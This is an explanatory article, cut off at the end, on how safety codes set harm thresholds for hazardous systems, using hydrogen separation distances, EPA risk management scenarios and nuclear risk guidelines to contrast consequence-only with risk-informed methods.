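# Risk-Informed and Consequence-Only Harm Thresholds in Safety Codes for Hazardous Systems

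## What a harm threshold in a safety code does

A safety code is a set of technical rules for building, placing and running something that can hurt people, such as a fuel store, a chemical works or a nuclear reactor. The people who write the code have to decide how much harm, or how great a chance of harm, is too much, and the limit they set is called a harm threshold.

Suppose a company wants to keep a bank of high-pressure hydrogen cylinders in the yard behind its warehouse. A fence marks the property line, and a neighbour's car park is on the other side. The code has to state how far the cylinders must be from the fence. This separation distance is the minimum a code requires between a hazardous system and people, buildings or other equipment.

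*Analyses to Support Development of Risk-Informed Separation Distances for Hydrogen Codes* (LaChance, Houf and colleagues, 2009), a Sandia National Laboratories study, lists the distances that American codes set between hydrogen systems and the property line in the mid-2000s. The International Fire Code set 3.1 metres, and a gas standard from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) set 1.5 metres. LaChance and colleagues also calculated how far from a burning leak a bystander would have to stand to be unharmed. For holes wider than about 2.4 millimetres, that distance was generally longer than the ones in the codes.

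Whether 1.5 metres was too short depends on the hazard, the scenario, the consequence and the harm criterion. The hazard is the compressed, flammable gas. A scenario is one specified accident, such as a leak of a given size that ignites at once and burns as a jet. The consequence is the scenario's effect at a given place, such as the heat that falls on a person at the fence. A harm criterion relates that heat to injury by giving the physical level at which a stated kind of harm begins. Radiant heat of 1.6 kilowatts per square metre does no harm even over a long exposure. Three minutes at 4.7 kilowatts per square metre has a low probability of killing a person, and a short exposure at 25 kilowatts per square metre causes third-degree burns. For gas that has not yet caught fire, the criterion can be a concentration, such as the 4% of hydrogen in air at which the mixture becomes flammable.

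The consequences of a leak can be calculated without knowing its frequency, the expected number of occurrences per year. In a quantitative risk assessment (QRA), analysts list scenarios, estimate the frequency and consequence of each, and add up the results. They report the total as individual risk, the yearly probability that the hazard kills a person at a given place, or as societal risk, the relation between the number of people an accident could kill and how often that happens. A lone attendant has the same individual risk as each person in a crowd of two hundred at the same distance from the cylinders, but the societal risk is much greater with the crowd. LaChance and colleagues used individual risk because a national code covers sites whose neighbors are not known in advance, and they assumed a person who never leaves the property line.

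The calculated risk is then compared with a risk guideline, a numerical level of risk that serves as a reference for what is acceptable but is not a strict pass mark. The NFPA group that LaChance and colleagues advised chose 2 deaths per 100,000 years of exposure at the line, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

### Ways of fixing the distance

The oldest method is expert judgement, in which a committee of industry experts agrees on a figure, usually without recording why. LaChance and colleagues suppose that the reasons were a mixture of good engineering practice, distances borrowed from fuels such as compressed natural gas, and anecdotes about past trouble. According to LaFleur (2017), in *Gaseous Hydrogen Separation Distances*, committees set hydrogen distances this way until 2010, based on the total volume of stored gas. The method has served many industries well, largely because committees amend the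 rules after accidents. It is weaker for a new technology. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Hydrogen and Fuel Cells Program Record* notes that the country had few hydrogen fuelling stations and that the people writing the codes had little experience to draw on.

A committee can instead calculate the distance. The most cautious way is to assume the worst accident, the largest leak, work out how far the heat stays above the harm criterion, and put the fence beyond that point. This takes so much land that LaChance and colleagues describe the distances as generally prohibitive, and it guards against accidents so rare that they would probably never occur. Sandia had a milder form of this problem in earlier work for the International Fire Code. Its staff calculated distances for holes between about 3 and 10 millimetres wide, found them large, and realised that they had no basis for choosing one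 hole size over another.

Committees therefore often choose a credible accident, one bad enough to plan for and likely enough to take seriously. The Compressed Gas Association, for instance, has suggested that the area of a typical leak is less than 20% of the flow area of the pipe or component. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes a similar European practice of basing safety zones on typical accidents, which need not be the worst credible ones. A safety distance based on either the worst accident or a credible one is a consequence-only threshold, because it limits the harm that the chosen accident may cause without explicitly accounting for how often the accident happens.

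The remaining two methods, risk-based and risk-informed, both use a QRA, and people often confuse them. For instance, LaChance and colleagues discuss one graph as an example of the risk-based approach but caption it "risk-informed". The two methods differ in what the committee does with the QRA result.

Under a risk-based rule, the calculated risk alone determines the separation distance. The analyst computes individual risk at increasing distances from the cylinders and sets the separation distance at the point where the risk drops below the limit. Under a risk-informed rule, the committee considers the same calculation together with safety margins, the consequences of particular accidents, lessons from real incidents, and defence in depth, which means having several independent protections so that safety never depends on just one. The committee may choose a longer distance than the QRA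 gives, or accept a calculated risk slightly above the guideline if it knows that the assumptions behind the figure were pessimistic.

The main objection to basing decisions solely on a calculated risk is uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), declined to endorse risk-based decisions for reactors, citing uncertainties in risk assessment such as completeness, since an analyst can include only the accidents that somebody has thought of. It still allowed probabilistic calculations to show compliance with particular limits, such as those on radiation dose. For hydrogen, there is also a practical objection. Ehrhart, Schroeder and Hecht (2022), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment Sensitivity Study*, found that risk-based distances vary considerably with the inputs and are hard to explain to code committees and to the local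 officials who enforce the codes.

### An example with three leak sizes

Suppose the cylinders in the yard can leak in only three ways. The figures are invented, but the reach grows about threefold for each tenfold increase in leak area, roughly as flame length does in Sandia's model.

| Leak | Leak size | Frequency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.1 per year (once in 10 years) | 4 m |
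| Medium | 10% | 0.004 per year (once in 250 years) | 12 m |
| Large | 100% | 0.001 per year (once in 1,000 years) | 40 m |

For simplicity, assume that a burning jet kills anyone within its reach and harms nobody beyond it. Assume also that the person by the fence is always there, and that one leak in a hundred both ignites and points at them. The individual risk at any spot is then one hundredth of the combined frequency of the leaks that can reach it.

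Closer than 4 metres, all three leaks count. Their frequencies add up to 0.105 per year, so the individual risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. Between 4 and 12 metres only the medium and large leaks matter, and the risk falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Between 12 and 40 metres only the large leak is left, at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Past 40 metres the risk is zero. With a guideline of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the methods give these distances:

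| Method | Distance | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | 5 m | The committee carries over its figure for natural gas |
| Worst accident | 40 m | Reach of the large leak |
| Credible accident | 4 m | Reach of the small leak, which makes up 95% of all leaks |
| Risk-based | 12 m | Nearest point where the calculated risk is below the guideline |
| Risk-informed | 15 m | The 12 m result, 3 m of margin, and a required shut-off valve |

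The 4-metre distance covers 95% of leaks, but a person standing there faces two and a half times the guideline risk, all of it from the leaks the committee set aside. The method has no step that would reveal this. LaChance and colleagues found the same problem in their hydrogen data, where a leak size that covered 95% of expected leaks left too much risk from the larger ones.

The 12-metre answer has a different weakness, which is that a threefold error in a single input can move the fence to 4 metres or 40. If large leaks happen three times as often as the table assumes, the risk between 12 and 40 metres rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the risk-based distance grows to 40 metres. If instead only one leak in three hundred ignites and points at the fence, the risk just past 4 metres drops to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the distance shrinks to 4 metres. In a real calculation with many leak sizes, the distance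 would change more gradually, but errors of that size are plausible because Ehrhart and colleagues describe the uncertainty in hydrogen leak frequencies as high, owing to a lack of data.

A risk-informed committee can treat 12 metres as a sensible starting point and add 3 metres because the reach of the medium leak is an estimate. The extra 3 metres don't protect against the large leak, which reaches 40 metres, so the committee also requires a valve that cuts off the flow. The resulting distance of 15 metres is still a judgement, and another committee with the same table might have chosen 14 or 20.

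### Why the contrast is less sharp than it looks

A consequence-only threshold contains no frequencies, but the people who set it have already made a judgement about probability. The NRC breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Traditional reactor licensing, in which engineers design against a fixed list of accidents, explicitly addresses only the first and third. Likelihood influences which accidents are on the list, a choice that the NRC says involves "implied, but unquantified, elements of probability".

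The NRC's older concept of a maximum credible accident referred to the accident with the most severe consequences among those whose occurrence in the lifetime of the facility "would appear to be credible". Analysts generally took this to mean that much of the reactor core melts but the containment building holds. A meltdown in which the containment also fails would be worse, so analysts who exclude it are judging it too unlikely, even if they don't write down a probability.

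In the hydrogen yard, the required distance depends heavily on that unwritten number. Over 30 years, the site can expect about three small leaks. The chance of at least one medium leak is about 11%, and of at least one large leak about 3%. A committee that takes "credible" to mean more likely than not will plan for the small leak and ask for 4 metres. If "credible" means a chance of one in ten, the distance is 12 metres, and at one in a hundred it is 40. Engineers who disagree about whether a ruptured pipe is credible are disagreeing about a probability, and they would get further if they each named one. Even the worst accident depends on which accidents were considered. LaChance and colleagues left explosions out of their hydrogen study because they assumed that gas released outdoors would not build up.

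A risk guideline of so many deaths per year also depends on a harm criterion, because it cannot be applied until someone has decided how much heat kills. Among the models that LaChance and colleagues compare, one puts the dose of heat that kills half the people exposed at 1,050 units and another at 2,380. If a committee counts burns as well as deaths, every harm distance in the table grows and the fence moves outwards, even though leaks are no more frequent.

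Risk-informed and consequence-only approaches can also produce rules that look identical. In the US Department of Energy's *April H2IQ Hour Webinar*, Ehrhart explained that his team used risk assessment to inform its choice of leak size for liquid hydrogen, but did not derive the size directly from it. The distances then came from applying physical harm criteria to that leak. The code therefore gives builders a table of distances in metres with no frequencies, much as it would if the committee had simply picked a credible accident. But because there is a risk assessment behind the table, someone who thinks the chosen leak is too small or the guideline too lax can find the assumption and challenge it. They can also see roughly what risk remains for a person standing at the minimum distance the code allows.

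People who set limits for AI systems face the same choice, because they too must set them before an accident happens, and planning for the worst imaginable accident would rule out most uses of the technology. They can specify only an ability or an amount of damage that no system may reach, or they can also estimate how often such damage would occur and compare the estimate with a guideline.

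## Setting a threshold from consequences alone

A committee that leaves frequency out of its threshold still has to decide how much harm is too much and which accident must stay below that level. Hydrogen requires separate harm criteria for radiant heat from a burning jet, a flash fire in a gas cloud that ignites late, and the pressure wave from an explosion.

### Heat, gas and pressure

The levels below come from LaChance and colleagues and from *Technical Justifications for Liquid Hydrogen Exposure Distances* (Ehrhart, Hecht and Schroeder, 2023). The latter, a Sandia study, is the basis for the liquid hydrogen distances in the 2023 edition of the NFPA's hydrogen code. Blast pressures are in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure.

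| Physical level | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1.6 kW/m² of radiant heat | No harm to a person, even over a long exposure |
| 4.7 kW/m² | Pain and first-degree burns after about 20 seconds |
| 25 kW/m² | Third-degree burns after a short exposure; damage to structures and equipment after a long one |
| 4% hydrogen in air | Death for people inside the cloud if it ignites |
| 1 psi (7 kPa) | Can knock a person over; breaks windows and damages houses |
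| 3 psi (21 kPa) | Can kill people outdoors; distorts steel-framed buildings |

The lowest heat flux in the table, 1.6 kW/m², is about one and a half times that of strong midday sunshine. The heat from a hydrogen jet fire falls to the highest value, 25 kW/m², at about the tip of the visible flame, so a fence placed there protects people from little more than touching the flame. The middle value began as a limit for workers. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry, uses it for emergency crews, and the International Fire Code uses it for employees near hydrogen vents. The NFPA's hydrogen code later adopted it for the property line, in place of 1.6 kW/m².

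For unburnt gas, the usual criterion is the 4% flammability limit. LaChance and colleagues assume that a flash fire kills everyone inside that boundary and nobody beyond it, because the flame crosses the cloud too fast for anyone to escape and then goes out. The International Fire Code has used a lower figure, 2%, as a no-harm level for vent systems, according to LaChance in *Risk-Informed Separation Distances for Hydrogen Refueling Stations*. The NFPA's hydrogen code raised its criterion from 4% to 8%, a change Ehrhart and colleagues explain by the mixture's ability to keep burning once lit. In a fast jet, the concentration roughly halves each time the distance doubles, so the 2% boundary lies about four times as far from the leak as the 8% boundary.

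A blast wave can severely damage a building at pressures unlikely to kill someone in the open. Ehrhart and colleagues cite a 1% chance of death at 2.5 psi, and lower estimates for people in the open, but unreinforced concrete or block walls can collapse at 2.2 to 2.9 psi. Someone indoors may therefore be in more danger than someone outside at the same distance, so a committee has to decide which of them its pressure criterion protects.

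### From heat to a chance of death

A heat flux is a rate, and how badly it burns someone depends on how long they stay in it. Engineers combine the two in a thermal dose:

V = I^(4/3) × t

Here I is the heat flux in kilowatts per square metre and t is the exposure time in seconds. Because of the exponent, doubling the flux multiplies the dose by 2.5, while doubling the exposure time only doubles it.

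At 4.7 kW/m² a person receives about 7.9 units of dose every second. For infrared heat, LaChance and colleagues list average thresholds of 105 units for a first-degree burn, 290 for a second-degree burn and 1,000 for a third-degree burn, which the person would reach after 13 seconds, 37 seconds and a little over two minutes. LaChance's conference paper puts second-degree burns at 20 seconds, earlier than these averages imply. After three minutes the dose is about 1,400.

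Analysts use a probit function to turn a dose into a probability of death. People differ in how much heat they can survive, and analysts assume that the logarithm of the fatal dose follows a bell curve across the population. The function converts the dose V into a score, Y = a + b ln V, where a and b are constants fitted to data on injuries and deaths. At a score of 5, half the people die. Each point above or below 5 is one standard deviation, so about 16% die at a score of 4 and about 84% at a score of 6.

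LaChance and colleagues list four such functions. For three minutes at 4.7 kW/m² the unrounded dose is 1,417, whose natural logarithm is 7.26, and the functions give these results:

| Function | Formula | Score | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsao and Perry | −12.8 + 2.56 ln V | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Opschoor and co-workers | −13.65 + 2.56 ln V | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Eisenberg | −14.9 + 2.56 ln V | 3.7 | 0.1 |
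| Lees, for clothed people | −10.7 + 1.99 ln (V/2) | 2.4 | 0.004 |

Eisenberg's formula comes from the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It relies on estimates of the heat that reached people, based on where they were, and LaChance and colleagues say the error in those estimates is unknown. They also describe the radiation in the bomb data as ultraviolet, whereas a fire burns people mainly with infrared, which injures skin at lower doses. Tsao and Perry kept Eisenberg's formula but multiplied the dose by about 2.27 to allow for infrared, a factor based on measurements of hydrocarbon fires. That factor accounts for the whole difference between the two formulas, since 2.56 × ln 2.27 is 2.1, the difference between their constants of −14.9 and −12.8. LaChance and colleagues consider the modified version even more questionable than the original, because it keeps the original's errors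 and adds a correction.

They nevertheless expect the truth to lie between the two, perhaps near the Opschoor formula, although they couldn't find its origin. They recommend running both and treating the results as bounds. One of their reasons for thinking Tsao and Perry too pessimistic is that a hydrogen flame radiates about half the share of its energy that a methane flame does. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the flame model already uses that smaller share to calculate the heat at the fence, and a person exposed to 4.7 kW/m² receives the same amount of heat whatever the fuel. Only a difference in the mix of wavelengths could justify a further discount.

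The formulas also fail badly outside short, intense exposures. Strong sunshine delivers about 1 kW/m², or one unit of dose per second, so Tsao and Perry's formula predicts that it would kill half the people exposed within 18 minutes. At 1.6 kW/m², the level that engineers accept as harmless, half would die in under 10 minutes. The dose equation ignores the heat a body sheds while absorbing more. The 0.8 may be too high for the same reason, since three minutes at 4.7 kW/m² is a long exposure to moderate heat.

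Suppose a committee wants no more than a 1% chance of death over three minutes of exposure. Tsao and Perry's formula gives a limit of about 1.9 kW/m² and Eisenberg's gives about 3.5 kW/m², both below 4.7 kW/m². LaChance and colleagues give a low probability of death for three minutes at 4.7 kW/m², which fits Eisenberg's formula but not Tsao and Perry's. Ehrhart and colleagues calculate an 80% probability of death for the same exposure with Tsao and Perry's formula, yet they use this heat flux for a group of distances that is supposed to leave negligible risk to people.

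The argument for 4.7 kW/m² is that hardly anyone would stand beside a hydrogen fire for three minutes. After 20 seconds, the calculated chance of death is almost zero even with the harsher formula. At 9 kW/m², nearly twice the heat, Ehrhart and colleagues calculate a chance of death of zero after 15 seconds, 6% after 30 seconds, and about 60% after a minute. The argument is reasonable for a healthy adult with a clear path away from the fire, but less so for someone who is trapped or cannot walk. A limit in kilowatts per square metre corresponds to a level of harm only for a given exposure time, and a builder who reads only the final distance in metres cannot tell which time the committee assumed.

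### The worst case and the credible case

To choose the accident, the committee has to assume a direction, a duration and an amount of gas as well as a hole size. LaChance and colleagues found that a jet pointing upwards has roughly half the harm distance of one pointing at the target. They also calculated the heat three metres from a small leak in a very high-pressure system, using the same hole size with two different amounts of gas. With 11 cubic metres, the pressure dropped quickly and a person would receive about 500 units of dose in 40 seconds, which they estimated would carry a 5% chance of death. With 99 cubic metres, the dose was about 2,000 and the estimated chance of death was 95%.

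Under its Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires two kinds of accident scenario from chemical plants and other sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The regulation, Part 68 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribes one of these, the worst case, in detail. The operator must assume that the largest amount held in any single vessel or pipe all escapes. A toxic gas is assumed to escape over ten minutes into a light wind and very stable air, which keeps the cloud concentrated. A flammable substance is assumed to vaporise and explode. The operator may count passive safeguards, such as a wall around a tank, if they would survive the accident, but not safeguards that have to activate, such as a valve or sprinkler. The operator then calculates the distance at which the toxic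 gas thins to a listed concentration or the blast pressure falls to 1 psi.

The alternative scenario must be more likely than the worst case, and it must reach beyond the site boundary unless no such scenario exists. Within those limits, the operator chooses the scenario using the plant's accident record and hazard studies, and may assume typical weather and working active safeguards. For a fire, the rule defines the harm criterion by both heat flux and exposure time, at 5 kW/m² for 40 seconds. This is a thermal dose of about 340 units, a little above the average threshold for a second-degree burn.

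Neither distance stops anyone from living or building inside it. The worst-case distance helps determine how strictly EPA regulates the plant. A plant can qualify for the lightest of three sets of duties if there are no homes, schools or other public places within that distance, it has had no recent accident with serious effects off site, and it has coordinated its emergency plans with local responders. If even one home is inside the distance, heavier duties apply, however unlikely the worst-case accident is. This consequence-only threshold triggers precautions rather than a prohibition.

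EPA is revising the program but will probably keep the scenarios. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February, would undo much of what the agency added in 2024. The main changes described in Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) concern reviews of safer technology, outside audits, public information, employee participation and natural hazards. None redefines the worst-case or alternative scenario. The rule was still a proposal in August, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) summarised it for companies.

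API Recommended Practice 752 covers permanent occupied buildings on process sites, such as control rooms and offices. A company may assess a building by a consequence-based or a risk-based method. Under the consequence-based method, it considers the explosions, fires and toxic releases that are realistic for that plant and identifies the one that would do the most harm to the people inside the building. This is the building's maximum credible event. The company then checks whether the building would protect the people inside from that event. If not, it can strengthen the building, move the people or reduce the hazard.

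Unlike EPA's worst case, API's credible event must have a reasonable probability of occurring, which the company judges from factors such as the plant's equipment, its operating conditions and the industry's accident history. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable damage or injury. EPA closely prescribes the worst case and lets the operator choose the alternative scenario, while API leaves both the accident and the acceptable harm largely to the company. Two companies could therefore correctly reach different answers for identical control rooms.

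### What leaving frequency out gains and costs

A consequence-only threshold is attractive mainly because it needs no failure data. An engineer can calculate how far a burning hydrogen jet reaches without knowing how often valves break, and an experiment can test the calculation. Ehrhart and colleagues compared their models with a large outdoor release of liquid hydrogen that the experimenters ignited. The wind blew the flame sideways, but the heat stayed within the distances the models had predicted. The blast model vastly overestimated the pressure. This was the only ignited release they had for comparison, but a frequency is harder to test even once. To check that large leaks happen once in 1,000 years, an analyst would need several thousand years of combined operating records. However, only a threshold based on the worst case avoids failure data completely, because choosing a credible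 accident requires a judgement about frequency.

Consequence-only thresholds are also easy to check. Two engineers who apply EPA's worst case to the same substance and largest vessel size should get nearly the same distance, and an inspector can repeat the calculation. Neighbours have more difficulty checking the result because a 1999 law limited public access to these analyses over security concerns, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that EPA's 2026 proposal would put other parts of the companies' plans on a public website but leave out the off-site analyses.

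The third argument is that the method covers rare disasters. If the largest accident can't reach the fence, the people beyond the fence are safe even when every estimate of how often that accident happens is wrong by a factor of a hundred. This argument is strong where the frequency is a guess and the possible death toll is high. But it, too, applies only to the worst case. Even EPA's worst case is limited, because it assumes that a single vessel empties and leaves out accidents that spread from one tank to the next.

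The cost of that protection is distance. EPA's guidance gives a simple formula for the distance in metres at which an exploding vapour cloud still produces 1 psi:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H / 4,680)^(1/3)

W is the mass of fuel in kilograms, H is its heat of combustion in kilojoules per kilogram, and 4,680 is the corresponding figure for TNT. The factor 0.1 comes from assuming that a tenth of the energy goes into the blast. The program covers hydrogen in quantities of 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms) or more, and hydrogen's heat of combustion is about 120,000 kilojoules per kilogram. A vessel holding 10,000 pounds gives a distance of about 385 metres, compared with the 1.5 metres that the old NFPA gas standard required at the property line.

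No city could keep 385 metres clear around every such vessel. Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that the distance is still useful because firefighters and hospitals need to know who lives within it. They are right, but they are conceding that it no longer works as a limit on where the vessel may stand. Under EPA's final rule, the distance can lead to heavier duties for the operator, but it doesn't keep anyone away from the plant. The hydrogen committees instead kept an enforceable distance and stopped basing it on the worst case.

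A second objection is that the method gives no credit for prevention. Mondaq reports EPA figures showing that serious accidents under the program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The plants' worst-case distances would be the same if the number had doubled. An operator who inspects the pipes twice as often gets no shorter distance, so the rule gives that operator no reason to inspect more.

The usual reply is that a consequence calculation can credit anything that changes the physics of the accident, such as a wall that blocks heat or a smaller tank that holds less fuel. But it can also credit changes that make leaks more likely. Suppose the operator replaces the 4,500-kilogram vessel with ten of 450 kilograms each. Because the formula takes the cube root of the mass, the worst-case distance drops from about 385 metres to about 180. The site still holds as much hydrogen, and it now has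 ten sets of valves and joints that can leak. The change may well be an improvement, because the largest single explosion is smaller, but small leaks will probably be more frequent, and the rule does not account for their frequency.

A valve that shuts automatically is harder to account for in a consequence-only rule, because the committee has to assume either that it always works or that it never does. If the valve cuts the exposure at 9 kW/m² from a minute to 15 seconds, the calculated chance of death falls from about 60% to zero. EPA assumes the valve fails in the worst case and permits the assumption that it works in the alternative scenario. Neither assumption is accurate for a valve that fails, say, one time in fifty. Ehrhart and colleagues add that gas already past the valve can keep burning after it closes.

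The finished hydrogen code gives an awkward credit for barrier walls, letting an operator halve the distances for a gaseous hydrogen store that has one. According to Ehrhart and colleagues, a risk calculation would have supported a cut of as much as 66%, and the committee chose 50% to be cautious. But the committee applied that percentage to distances that came from a different kind of analysis, a consequence calculation for one leak size. Ehrhart and colleagues suggest directly examining, for future editions, how much walls reduce the heat and pressure.

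The strongest objection to the credible-accident version is that its choice of accident is arbitrary. EPA's alternative scenario only has to be more likely than the total loss of the largest vessel. A dripping flange and a torn hose both qualify, although the release from the flange may barely cross the fence while the release from the hose may reach a school. Supporters answer that experienced engineers in the same industry tend to pick similar accidents, and that a written list of typical ones, such as hose failures and overfilled tanks, narrows the choice further. Both arguments are weaker for a new fuel with few accidents to learn from.

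The choice can also change for reasons that have little to do with the plant. EPA's 2026 proposal would remove the explicit requirement to consider natural hazards, including the effects of climate change, in hazard studies. Mondaq reports that one of EPA's reasons is that only about 3% of the program's reportable accidents involved natural hazards. This argument from frequency may be fair, but the share of past accidents does not indicate how severe the next one will be. People value worst-case planning for rare events such as a flood that disables several safeguards at once.

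A separate EPA rule, on worst-case spills into water, is arbitrary in a different way. A site meets the rule's initial criteria if it holds at least 1,000 times the reportable quantity of a hazardous substance and is within half a mile of navigable water or a channel leading to it. Further tests then determine whether a spill could cause substantial harm. The initial criteria don't include the condition of the tanks, so a site just over half a mile away is exempt even if its tanks are corroded. In October 2026 EPA postponed the compliance date from 2027 to 2030 and deleted references to climate change from the rule. National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) notes that the deletion may narrow the range of scenarios that sites have to consider. A company could then plan for a smaller spill even though its tanks and the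 river had not changed.

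## Choosing the risk guideline

A committee that takes accident frequency into account still has to decide how much total risk is acceptable. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority made one of the earliest proposals. He suggested that reactor engineers estimate the frequency of each accident, rather than design only against accidents judged credible, and accept a large release of radioactivity only if it was rare enough.

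Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, reproduce the line Farmer drew to express this rule. It gives the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release, measured in curies of iodine-131, one of the volatile substances that matter most in a reactor accident. When the release is ten times as large, the acceptable frequency is about 32 times lower. A tenfold reduction would have let accidents of every size contribute equally to the expected harm, so Farmer's line is stricter on the largest ones. He also proposed an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

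The line applies to one accident at a time. A reactor with fifty possible accidents just below the line would meet it but carry far more risk than a reactor with one such accident. Farmer expected only a few accidents to come near the line at any reactor. The line is also defined by the amount of iodine released, although the same amount would harm more people near a city than in open country. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that met Farmer's line, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

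Whether a risk is negligible depends on what it is compared with. At the same 1967 symposium as Farmer, Adams and Stone of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board suggested comparing it with the differences in death rates between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland. They argued that an added risk smaller than those differences would be too slight to notice, but left the figure to the government. They estimated that over a plant's 30-year life, the risk would shorten each neighbour's life expectancy by about six days on average. As Griesmeyer and Okrent point out, the loss would fall entirely on the people killed, who would each lose far more than six days.

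In 1975 another British writer, Bowen, compared the risk with the benefits of industry. Life expectancy in Britain was rising by about 0.05 years each year, which he attributed to society's overall investment, including industry. An annual death risk of 10⁻⁵ from a new plant would roughly cancel one year's gain, so he proposed 10⁻⁵ as the limit for a single facility. He later said privately that 10⁻⁴ might be more practical for someone living near a large chemical works.

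### The American safety goal

The NRC began work on a numerical goal after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. The early proposals described in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* differed widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, wanted an individual risk below 10⁻⁵ per year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴, which he equated with the normal risks of daily life. He also proposed a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards.

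The NRC's 1986 policy starts from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The NRC turned this principle into two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC had first proposed a 50-mile radius for the cancer objective. The radius matters because most of the exposure occurs close to the plant, so averaging over a wider area makes the risk look smaller.

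The NRC chose 0.1% because, at that level, people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it. The NRC added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The figure rests on a judgement about what would worry people nearby, and 0.05% or 0.2% would fit that judgement just as well.

The 1986 policy says that the goals are not a sole basis for licensing a reactor. In March 2026 the NRC issued a new licensing framework, Part 53, which gives risk calculations a larger role. It also gives applicants more say by letting them propose their own risk metrics and performance objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed its proposal on health objectives before issuing the rule. Part 53 keeps a consequence-only threshold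 alongside the risk metrics, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes as a radiation dose limit of 25 rem for the accidents that a reactor must be designed to withstand.

### The British bands

In Britain, an individual risk above 10⁻⁴ per year is intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Carter, Hirst and two colleagues, all from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explain this requirement in *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (2001). The operator has to keep reducing the risk, whether or not it can afford to, until the risk is broadly acceptable or a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

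If the guideline is a single limit, an operator who meets it has no further duty. In the British middle band, an operator at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would still have to fit a better valve if the valve were cheap. American radiation rules contain a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable". *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed removing the phrase while keeping the numerical exposure limits. Operators might then have less reason to go below the limits.

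HSE also advises local planners on building near chemical sites, using risk contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. Each contour gives the chance that a person who is always at home receives a dangerous dose or worse, not the chance that they die. A dangerous dose would cause severe distress to everyone exposed and kill about 1% of them. The risk of death at the 10 in a million contour can therefore be much lower than 10 in a million per year, and a committee that adopted the number without the dangerous-dose criterion would be setting a different limit.

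### How the hydrogen group chose its number

LaChance and colleagues note that US and Canadian law does not define acceptable risk, so the NFPA task group had no American limit to adopt. The group based its guideline on risk to the public, for whom limits are usually ten to a hundred times stricter than for workers, and counted deaths rather than injuries. It chose a fatality risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year after considering the risks from everyday accidents, petrol stations and fires, as well as other countries' limits.

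#### Everyday accidents

This comparison rests on the principle that hydrogen should not substantially increase the risk people already face from accidents they cannot control. Accidents kill about 3.8 in 10,000 Americans each year, and the guideline is about 5% of that. The European Integrated Hydrogen Project (EIHP) and the European Industrial Gases Association (EIGA) had applied the same principle with very different percentages. Both started from an accident risk of 2 in 10,000, the figure LaChance and colleagues cite for other countries.

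| Body | Share of existing risk | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, for reactors | 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EIHP | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Spain | 5% of the risk to children | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NFPA task group | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| EIGA | 17.5% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The highest percentage is 175 times the lowest, so the principle does little to determine the number. LaChance and colleagues also wrongly describe the guideline as about twice EIGA's value. By their own figures, it is a little over half that value.

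If the task group had used the NRC's 0.1%, its limit would have been 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, about fifty times stricter. But the NRC averages the risk over people within a mile, while the hydrogen guideline protects an imaginary person who never leaves the property line. In the yard example, a hydrogen fire reaches tens of metres at most. If people were spread evenly over the surrounding mile and only those within 40 metres faced a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average would be about 10⁻⁸, well below the NRC's limit. The hydrogen group was far more lenient towards the person at the fence, but that doesn't mean hydrogen stores are more dangerous to a neighbourhood than reactors.

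#### Petrol stations

The group also wanted hydrogen fuelling to be no more dangerous than fuelling with petrol or natural gas. LaChance and colleagues found no published risk assessment for either kind of station, so they used records of fires at American petrol stations from 1994 to 1998. Fires killed an average of 2 people a year across roughly 100,000 stations, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per station per year, which matches the guideline.

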